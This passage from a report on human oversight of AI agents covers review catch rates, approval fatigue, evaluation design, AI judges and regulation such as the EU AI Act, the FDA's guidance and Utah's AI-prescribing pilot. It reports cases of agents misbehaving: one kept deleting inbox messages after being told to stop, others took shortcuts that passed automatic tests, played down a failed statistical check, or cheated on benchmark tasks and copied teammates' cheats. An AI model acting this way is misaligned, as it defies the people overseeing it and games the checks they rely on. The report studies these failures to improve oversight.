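But the supervising doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. When they edited the early-career doctors' files, they improved the diagnosis in 12 of 60. The supervisors were evidently better at correcting people than at correcting a system whose diagnoses were usually right already. Lonkar wants organisations to count harmful corrections, like those 13, separately from useful ones.

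The review is still useful because the doctor takes responsibility for the decision and can refuse to send advice when the interview left too much out. g-AMIE asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, though this was more than either human group. The result suggests that a supervising doctor would do better to look for missing questions than to rework the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues say their set-up probably underestimates clinicians, who don't normally work this way.

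### Watching, and checking afterwards

Monitoring works only if the agent stops when someone tells it to. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A limit built into the software would have been safer than an instruction in plain language.

The person also has to know what to watch. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on recordings of fruit flies. One task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher's first check was a simple graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. A few signals like this, chosen by someone who knows the subject, are far easier to follow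 than a scrolling log.

Even a good signal misses some faults. For example, if the agent moves data between a programming language that starts numbering at zero and another that starts at one, every label can shift by one video frame, but the legs still alternate and the graph still looks right.

Checking afterwards gives reviewers more time but can leave them with too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lay farthest apart. Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss serious errors. In the fly laboratory, an agent that had to average the speeds of a group of flies used the speed of a single fly instead. That speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent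 had reached its answer.

Reviewing a sample is better for estimating how often a system fails than for catching particular failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 letters contain a serious error, and reviewers read 50 letters and catch 60% of the serious errors in them. They will find none about three times in four. Sampling therefore makes most sense once closer review has shown that errors are rare. Utah follows this order in its pilot of AI-issued prescriptions.

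### The dispute over approving each step

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that rules prescribing how people must interact with agents, such as approving every action, would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The argument is fairly strong, even though Anthropic sells a product that is more attractive with fewer interruptions. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every request, few actions are irreversible, and a person who has clicked "yes" two hundred times in a day may be less prepared for the request that matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

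Passi and Singh treat failure as normal in agents. A person states a goal, the agent turns it into a plan and carries out the plan with tools, and meaning can get lost at either step. Better agents will still fail, though less often, and their failures will be harder to notice. So they argue that oversight will always be necessary, and that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Their best point is that when companies put a person "in control" without the time, knowledge or authority to supervise, that person is mainly there to take the blame.

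"Always" is too strong if it means a person must look at every task. An agent that sorts holiday photographs will sometimes fail, but for most people checking its work isn't worth the trouble. The claim is more convincing if oversight includes limits set in advance and records that someone can examine later, as it does in their account.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities oversight needs. Users have to pursue their own goals, approve actions, judge accuracy and foresee harm all at once, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Their attention fades, and over months their skills do too. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents will learn to write plans that are easy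 to skim.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns the use of AI in general rather than the supervision of agents. Some of the evidence is early or self-reported. Sánchez's review includes one of the more direct findings on lost skill. After AI became routine in colonoscopy, doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened.

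The three positions overlap more than their tone suggests. None treats approval of every action as enough. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend letting agents act freely within set bounds and grouping related actions into one review. All three support people being able to see what an agent is doing and stop it. The two critical papers share an author, Samir Passi, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence.

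The sources differ over whether a person who can intervene will notice when to. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they do notice. In the farming trial, however, experts could have overruled the agent at any point and mostly went along with its preferences. These findings can both be true, because people notice an agent that is stuck or breaking things but are much less likely to notice a defensible choice that they would not have made themselves. For high-stakes, open-ended work, this favours a few compulsory stops for human review at the choices that determine the answer, as in HLER, and fewer requests about everything else.

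### Which measures help the reviewer?

Mitchell and colleagues list measures that might support a reviewer's judgement but test none of them. Other experiments provide direct or indirect evidence for some of these measures.

**Recording one's own view first** is meant to prevent anchoring, and it leaves a record to compare with the final decision. The evidence for it is indirect. Having an opinion is not much protection, because participants in the farming trial often switched to the agent's side after taking the other, but they hadn't written down a commitment before the agent gave its view. The mammogram readers who never saw the AI's result are closer to what Mitchell and colleagues propose. Forming a view uses up part of the time the AI saves. For the training programme, an official could take ten minutes to write down the outcome and comparison group they expect, without doing any of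 the analysis. Early evidence suggests that people dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, so some users will resent even that.

**Showing the best case for each option** has been only partly tested, with a discouraging result. Sepsis physicians who saw two or three possible treatments chose no better than those who saw no advice. But the treatments were listed without arguments for them, and some were better than others. The farming trial had no agent that argued both sides, so it can't show whether such an agent would have left the experts freer to choose.

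**Giving the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the agent** has better support. In one HLER study, the AI set out to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme had affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. This comparison assumes that the two groups followed similar trends before the scheme began. A standard test, run by fixed code, showed clearly that they hadn't. In its early drafts, the AI played this down and tried to work around it, but the test result stayed on the record, and the person at the last gate refused to publish.

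Across the workflows with human gates, replacing the AI's own code with fixed code cut failures from 45% to 20%. The change also altered the studies themselves, so the drop doesn't show how much the reviewer benefited. Giving a reviewer more evidence doesn't always help. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge passed more wrong answers when it saw the agent's data without an explanation of what the figures measured.

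**Limiting the number of requests** is the only one of the four that has been tested directly with people. When a model screened out harmless actions in Yan's experiment, seven of the ten remaining requests were oversteps, compared with seven of eighteen for people asked to approve every action. Participants still approved 46% of those oversteps, so fewer requests saved time but didn't make people more selective. The study lasted only eleven minutes, so it couldn't show a benefit that might appear only after hours of use, when people asked to approve every action have stopped reading.

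Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work, and giving reviewers a break or different work when they miss one. They propose rotating people between tasks with and without AI, and not letting anyone give an approval they would gain from. These are sensible ideas borrowed from other fields, but their effect on people who supervise AI agents is mostly unknown. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has its own risk. If managers use the results to judge performance, staff may learn to look attentive by leaving each request open for a minute before approving it.

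## How can one find out what a particular task needs?

Published experiments used other people's tasks, reviewers and models, so an organisation can learn more by testing its own AI system and review arrangements on its own work before relying on them. The steps below run roughly from least to most effort. A retirement toast needs only the first, while a decision about a public programme may need all six.

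| Step | What the organisation does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify | Writes down the exact use, the worst plausible error, and the choices on which competent people could differ | How much testing the task deserves |
| 2. Remove context | Deletes one piece of information at a time from complete requests | What a briefing must contain |
| 3. Repeat and vary | Runs the same request several times and in slightly different versions | Whether one good answer predicts the next |
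| 4. Grade | Has experts score answers against a written rubric | How often the answers are good enough |
| 5. Plant errors | Slips known mistakes into work that reviewers are checking | The reviewers' catch rate |
| 6. Run a limited trial | Gives the system to some staff, chosen at random | Whether decisions improve |

### Stating the use and removing context

The first step requires a more precise statement of use than "we'll use it for policy analysis". *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that an institution write a "Validity Case", which states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it and the uses that the evidence permits. For example, a system may accurately predict how long job applicants would stay, but that doesn't show that applicants predicted to leave early lack diligence, or that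 the employer should reject them. Similarly, evidence that an agent can summarise the training programme's results doesn't show that it can recommend closing the programme.

For the second step, staff can take 20 past requests for which they know what a good answer contains, delete one piece of information at a time and score the new answers, much as Wen and colleagues did with UNDERSPEC-DR. Suppose complete requests score 80 out of 100 on average. Deleting the number of trainees lowers the score only to 78, because the agent finds the number in the files, but deleting the minister's aim lowers it to 45. Staff should then include the aim in every briefing. They should also run the complete requests several times to see how much the scores vary, since a two-point drop could be due to chance.

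This test can only remove what somebody thought to write down. If nobody mentioned that one region counted its trainees differently, the "complete" request lacks that fact too. An experienced colleague might find such gaps by checking the answers to the complete requests for faults.

### Repeating and varying the question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently 18 models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, order or layout.

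Each model answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, are all right. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A model that is perfect on three questions and wrong once in six on the fourth gets 96% of its answers right, but its family score is only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

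| Model | Single answers right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% on the stricter score. The stricter score matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because that person will use the system repeatedly on similar cases without knowing which answers are wrong. Single-answer accuracy predicts how many wrong answers a large set will contain, but it doesn't show whether success on one case is a reason to skip checking the next.

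In this test it was a poor reason. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it had usually answered the other three correctly all six times. Someone who tried those three would have had no warning about the fourth. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, so checking one model's answer with another would often not have helped.

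The 86% does not estimate everyday reliability. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Sixteen right answers in a row is also a demanding standard. A system that was right 99% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would meet it only 85% of the time.

A model's settings also affect its performance. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% when set to reason at length and 63.1% at low effort, so an organisation should test the settings it will use.

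Good answers to an open task can differ in wording and emphasis, so the test has to compare conclusions. Staff could change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the regions in a spreadsheet, and see whether the agent still recommends keeping the programme. If the recommendation changes, either it depended on something irrelevant or the case is very close, and the minister would want to know in both cases. Getting the same recommendation every time is less informative, because an agent can consistently favour one of several defensible options, as in the farming trial.

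### How many clean cases are enough?

Under Lijo's rule, the number of cases needed for a clean audit is three divided by the error rate. If a system errs with probability p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n = 3/p. Zero errors in n cases therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. At that confidence level, supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one.

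The stakes determine how low the error rate, p, must be before review can be dropped. By the expected-loss rule, review stops being worth its cost when p falls below c ÷ (d × L), where c is the cost of review, d the catch rate and L the loss from an error. Dropping review therefore requires about 3 × d × L ÷ c clean cases. These are the results when a review costs $100 and catches 60% of errors, as in the dose example.

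| Loss from an error | Review is worthwhile above this error rate | Clean cases needed to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 30 | 90 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 300 | 900 |
| $5 million | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |

A hospital could quickly collect 900 dose calculations and check them with simple software. A ministry may face fewer than 90 decisions about closing a programme in a generation, so testing cannot show that it can do without review. It would do better to improve the briefing and the review.

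The bound also assumes that graders find every error. If they notice only 20% of serious faults in programme reports, finding none in 3,000 reports supports a serious-fault rate below 1 in 200, not below 1 in 1,000.

Graders may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in computing education in which 28 graders shared a rubric but showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent when they regraded work they had already marked. In a UK clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. If strictness had the same effect on the grading of 3,000 reports, it would change about 120 verdicts. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce only three real errors, so the count would depend mostly on who did the grading.

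Two or more experts should grade the same sample separately before anyone counts errors. If they disagree because the rubric is vague, they can rewrite it. If they still disagree, the task is more open than it looked, and their disagreements show which choices need to go to the person responsible.

The bound is even weaker when inputs change, because it applies only to cases like those tested. If 30 of 3,000 patients had kidney disease, zero errors among those 30 is evidence only that the error rate for such patients is below about 10%. Repeating one question 3,000 times also doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases. The system may change too. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to a newer model. An organisation that had spent months collecting error-free cases with the old model would have had to start again.

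### How many human ratings to keep

Expert grading is expensive, so organisations often use another AI model as a judge. They commonly compare the judge with experts on a small sample and, if the two agree well enough, let the judge grade everything else alone. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes using the human ratings to correct the judge instead of discarding them.

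The judge rates every answer, and experts rate a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge gives 2,000 reports an average of 7.5 out of 10, but the experts' scores on the sample average 0.8 lower than the judge's. The corrected average is 6.7. Because the sample is random, the correction works even if the judge is poor, though the result is then less precise.

Let n* be the number of human ratings the organisation would need without a judge, and N the number of answers the judge rates. R² is the share of the variation in the experts' ratings that the judge's ratings predict. When every answer has the same chance of going to an expert, Kim's equation can be rearranged to give

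human ratings needed = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N/n* − R²).

With a target of 200 ratings and 2,000 answers rated by the judge, the formula gives these results.

| R² | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 144 |
| 0 | 200 |

Adding more AI ratings soon stops helping. At an R² of 0.7, one still needs at least 60 human ratings, however many answers the AI judge rates.

R² is likely to be lower on open tasks. Kim cites research on 21 aspects of empathetic communication, in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement). An organisation can collect more human ratings where the AI judge predicts them badly. In Kim's example, two groups have 500 answers each and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3. The most efficient split is 33 human ratings for the first group and 61 for the second. In the cases Kim examined, such splits required at most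 about 13% fewer human ratings than sampling both groups equally.

The organisation needs a pilot study to estimate R². The method also treats the experts' ratings as correct, which is doubtful when experts disagree. It estimates average quality rather than how often rare disasters happen. Two hundred ratings can estimate an 80% pass rate to within about six percentage points, but they can't show that a dangerous error happens less than once in 1,000 cases.

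### When the judged system changes

Ratings of an old version of an agent may not correct an AI judge's mistakes about a new version. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared AI judges' verdicts with software test results for 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 problems. The same judges accepted more failed fixes as the agent became more capable, presumably because a better agent's mistakes look more like correct work.

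Suppose 60% of an old agent's answers are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. A new agent gives the same share of good answers, but its bad ones are more convincing. The judge still accepts 90% of the good answers but now accepts 50% of the bad ones. Its overall acceptance rate rises from 70% to 74%, even though the new agent is no better.

Correcting with the old error rates makes this worse. The standard formula subtracts 40% and divides by the difference between 90% and 40%. For the new agent, it gives (74% − 40%) ÷ 50% = 68%, which doubles the false improvement from four points to eight. In Li's coding data, such a correction raised the error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase may be statistical noise, which the division also magnifies.

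Li therefore recommends running both versions on the same tasks and checking a sample of their current outputs. The judge saved little work in that comparison, since adding its verdicts to 80 checked tasks narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 5%. Kim's method can still work after an upgrade if experts rate a sample from the new version, but the old R² may no longer give the right sample size.

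### Planting errors and shortcuts

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The breakdown by type of error may be more useful than the total. If reviewers found nine of ten wrong figures but only three of ten unsuitable comparison groups, they need help with comparison groups.

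The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes and be about as rare, because people watch less closely when little goes wrong. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the work is used.

A similar method can catch agents that cheat by passing a task's checks without doing what the user wanted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) built detectable shortcuts into computer tasks so that software could automatically record whether an agent used one. Human inspectors and AI judges can both miss cheating, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the counts from its AI monitor as lower bounds.

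How much an organisation should worry about cheating depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated in 25 ordinary work scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that IT之家 reported.

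| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In 100 runs like these, one would expect GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat about once and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 63 times. A company using Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to examine how the agent did almost every job, which may cost more than the agent saves. With GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewers could spend more of their time on missing context and questionable choices.

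Small differences in the table mean little, since Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee consistency. Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Gemini 4 Neon but did much worse on the strict score in *Humanity's First Exam*.

An agent's setting can affect its behaviour as much as its model does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents that saw a cheat, 94% cheated too when it had been accepted, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. An organisation that plans to use a team of agents should therefore test them as a team, and should probably delete rejected cheats from any shared record.

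### What a trial can establish

Unlike these tests, a randomised trial can show whether people make better decisions with the system than without it. It assigns people at random to work with or without the system, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from the kind of people who choose to use it.

Even a good trial measures only an average effect for the people, model, task and period it covers. It may be far too small to detect rare harms. If a trial shows no benefit, the advice may have been bad, or the system may have presented good advice in an unhelpful way.

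Many trials also ignore how people change as they keep using AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. It distinguishes four effects. In the hypothetical example below, people who have never had the AI make 70% of decisions correctly. People who have it get 80% right on first use, 74% after long use, and 64% if they then lose it.

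| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use, against never having had the AI | +10 points |
| Habituation | Long use, against first use | −6 points |
| Global | Long use, against never having had it | +4 points |
| Skilling | Losing the AI after long use, against never having had it | −6 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial of this system would show a ten-point benefit, but the lasting benefit is four points, and staff have become worse at working without it.

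Some trials show each person the AI's advice on a random selection of cases and withhold it on the rest. This can bias the results, because the person may have come to depend on the AI or learned to ignore its warnings, so the cases without advice no longer show how they would work without AI. Giving the AI to some people throughout the trial and never to others avoids this problem, but it measures only the AI's overall effect.

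Wang and Baiocchi propose adding people who start using the AI at different times and people who stop at different times. Comparing new users with long-standing users on the same day shows habituation, and comparing people who have just stopped with people who never started shows any change in skill. This design needs more participants for the same precision. It also assumes that the AI system stays fixed and that the system recommends a single decision, so it suits a diagnostic tool better than a chatbot that its developer updates every few months. An organisation that widens use gradually in a staged pilot could also stagger when people start.

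### Measuring over-reliance in conversation

Researchers traditionally measured over-reliance by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's recommendation and seeing whether they changed their minds. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If an analyst first guesses that training raised wages by 3%, sees the AI's estimate of 7% and settles on 6%, the weight is 0.75. If the right answer is 3%, the analyst relied on the AI too much.

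Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why this approach fails in open conversation. Suppose an official asks a chatbot what to consider about the training programme. The chatbot mentions wages first, so the official asks for wage data, discusses them for half an hour and then writes a report. The official never gave an independent first answer, and there was no single recommendation to accept or reject. Some of the chatbot's points may have been right and others wrong. As in the farming trial, there may also be no correct answer to count mistakes against.

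Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several replacements, such as tracking how a person's position changes from turn to turn, comparing the AI's text with the final version, and recording whether people check sources. These measure different things. An official who rewrote every sentence would look independent when the texts were compared, even if the chatbot had decided the report should be about wages.

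They also suggest judging reliance by its results, sometimes weeks later. By this standard, people over-rely when they follow the system and fail to reach their goal. This makes sense across many similar cases, but a single result can mislead because good advice sometimes turns out badly.

A ministry could instead adapt the farming trial's method. It could randomly assign half of its analysts an agent that favours wages and the other half one that favours reach, and tell them about the difference afterwards. They would work on an old case, so the test wouldn't affect a real decision. If the two groups' reports make different recommendations, the agent is influencing a choice that belongs to the minister. With 20 analysts, only a large effect would be detectable.

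## What conditions do laws, regulators and AI companies set?

An organisation's own tests can show how much review a task needs, but a law or contract may require more, or a different kind. These rules usually require a person between the AI system and the people its output affects. That person can do little good unless they have enough context to judge the output and the time and authority to disagree with it.

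| Rule | What it requires | Context to judge | Time and authority to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People who can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Knowledge of the system, little about the case | Authority, but no mention of time |
| EU data protection law | A person who can change an automated decision | All the relevant data, plus the affected person's side | Authority, but no set time |
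| US guidance on clinical software | A clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation | Detailed, including what is missing | Urgent decisions don't qualify |
| Utah's acne pilot | Physicians who approve first, then review later | Mostly what the AI had | Power to refuse at first, later only to correct |
| AI companies' usage policies | A qualified professional's review or involvement | Assumed from the qualification | Not covered |
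| Court rules for lawyers | A lawyer who answers for every filing | The lawyer knows the case | Full authority, but the lawyer has to find the time |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to make sure people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

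A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider a second check disproportionate, even though a false match in those uses could lead to an arrest.

Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, shows that the July 2026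 amendments did not change the duty to assign competent overseers.

The two articles require the overseer to have authority and to understand the system, but they require little knowledge of the case. The closest requirement is that deployers who control the input data must make sure it is relevant and representative. A recruiter could fully understand a ranking tool and still not know that an applicant's two-year employment gap was sick leave. Neither article specifies how much time the overseer should have, though a court could decide that "support" includes time.

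Neither article's high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

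The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, mostly concerns decisions about individuals, so it leaves out much open-ended policy advice. The list includes access to vocational training, so a system that chose who got a place on the ministry's training programme would probably be high-risk. An agent that advised the minister to close the whole programme probably would not be, even though closure would affect every trainee.

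### When a machine decides alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

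That right involves the person most likely to know what the system is missing. A rejected borrower can explain that an unpaid bill belonged to someone else with the same name. But the explanation comes after the decision, and only if the borrower objects.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee click "confirm" on every decision. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this tactic in guidelines from 2017, revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

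The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In the SCHUFA case, the bank almost always refused applicants with low scores.

How often a bank follows a score is useful evidence, but like the approval rate in Claude Code, it isn't enough to tell whether anyone thought about the case.

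### Software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the agency's view of the exemption. The guidance is not binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists four conditions:

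1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision instead of replacing or directing it.
4. The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that fails a condition remains subject to the FDA's device rules, which can include review before sale. In effect, the exemption lets a clinician's ability to check the advice replace some of the FDA's checking.

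For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends explaining in plain language what information the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and which patients their data covered. The software should also show what is missing or unexpected in the current patient's record. For the child whose kidney condition nobody mentioned, a notice that the record contains no kidney test would prompt the doctor to check the child's kidney function before trusting the dose.

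The FDA also does not think software meets the fourth condition if the decision is critical and time-sensitive, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the software's reasoning. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act fast. Its examples pair software it would not regulate with similar software it would.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates it as a device |
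|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements |

The law firm Covington complained in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which analysed an earlier version from 6 January, that the FDA had not explained when a decision counts as "time critical". The examples help with the clear cases, but not with those in between, where a doctor might have five minutes or five hours to decide.

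All the software in the left-hand column gives a single answer. A single specific recommendation technically fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. That concession seems reasonable, since physicians in the sepsis experiment who saw a list of options did no better than those who saw one recommendation.

Of all these rules, the FDA's guidance deals most directly with both context and time. Its weakness is that it covers whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, but not whether clinicians actually do. The FDA says some developers may need to test this ability with users, but doctors on a busy ward may not read an explanation that they all understood in a test.

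### Utah lets an AI prescribe

The FDA's exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, because no clinician reviews the advice before it reaches the patient. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The pilot initially requires a physician's approval but gradually removes the clinician from most cases.

Utah's Office of AI Policy can relax a rule for a limited, supervised period if the relevant regulator agrees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla a twelve-month period of this kind and states that this is not an endorsement. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, so the company can't shift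 that responsibility to patients by telling them to check with a doctor.

In a Utah pilot, adults with mild to moderate acne answer a questionnaire and photograph their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and anything else goes to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Patients have weekly check-ins and can message a physician at any time.

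Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

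To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval.

The first 100 patients are enough to detect a bad system. If physicians' true rate of agreement with the prescriptions were 80%, Nolla would have almost no chance of reaching the 95% target. If it were 90%, the chance would be about 6%. But 95 agreements out of 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 89% to 98%.

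A hundred patients provide far less information about rare harm. The table below gives the chance of seeing no serious adverse events, assuming that someone notices every event that occurs.

| True rate of serious harm | None among 100 patients | None among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

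If none of 500 patients had a serious event, that would support a rate below about 1 in 170 (three divided by 500). The evidence would be even weaker for small groups. If eight of the first 100 patients had very dark skin and all eight had good results, the failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 31%. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could fill some of these gaps, depending on which patients they covered and how it judged the answers.

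The later samples will miss many individual mistakes. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are seriously wrong, a 10% sample would include none of the five in 59% of months. Reviewing every side effect should catch some of the mistakes the samples miss, but it would not catch the case of a patient whose rash was never acne and who stopped using the cream without telling anyone.

Physicians can also agree with the AI when it is wrong. They are approving a prescription the AI has already written, so they may defer to it, and they mostly have the same photographs and answers as the AI. If the patient forgot to mention a pregnancy, which makes some acne creams unsuitable, both may miss it. A fairer test would have physicians write their own prescription for some patients before seeing the AI's.

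Even so, the design suits the task. Mild acne is common, the treatments are well understood, and a patient can usually stop using a cream that doesn't work. Under the expected-loss rule, a small possible loss justifies less checking. The same numbers would be far too small for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

### The dispute over prescription renewals

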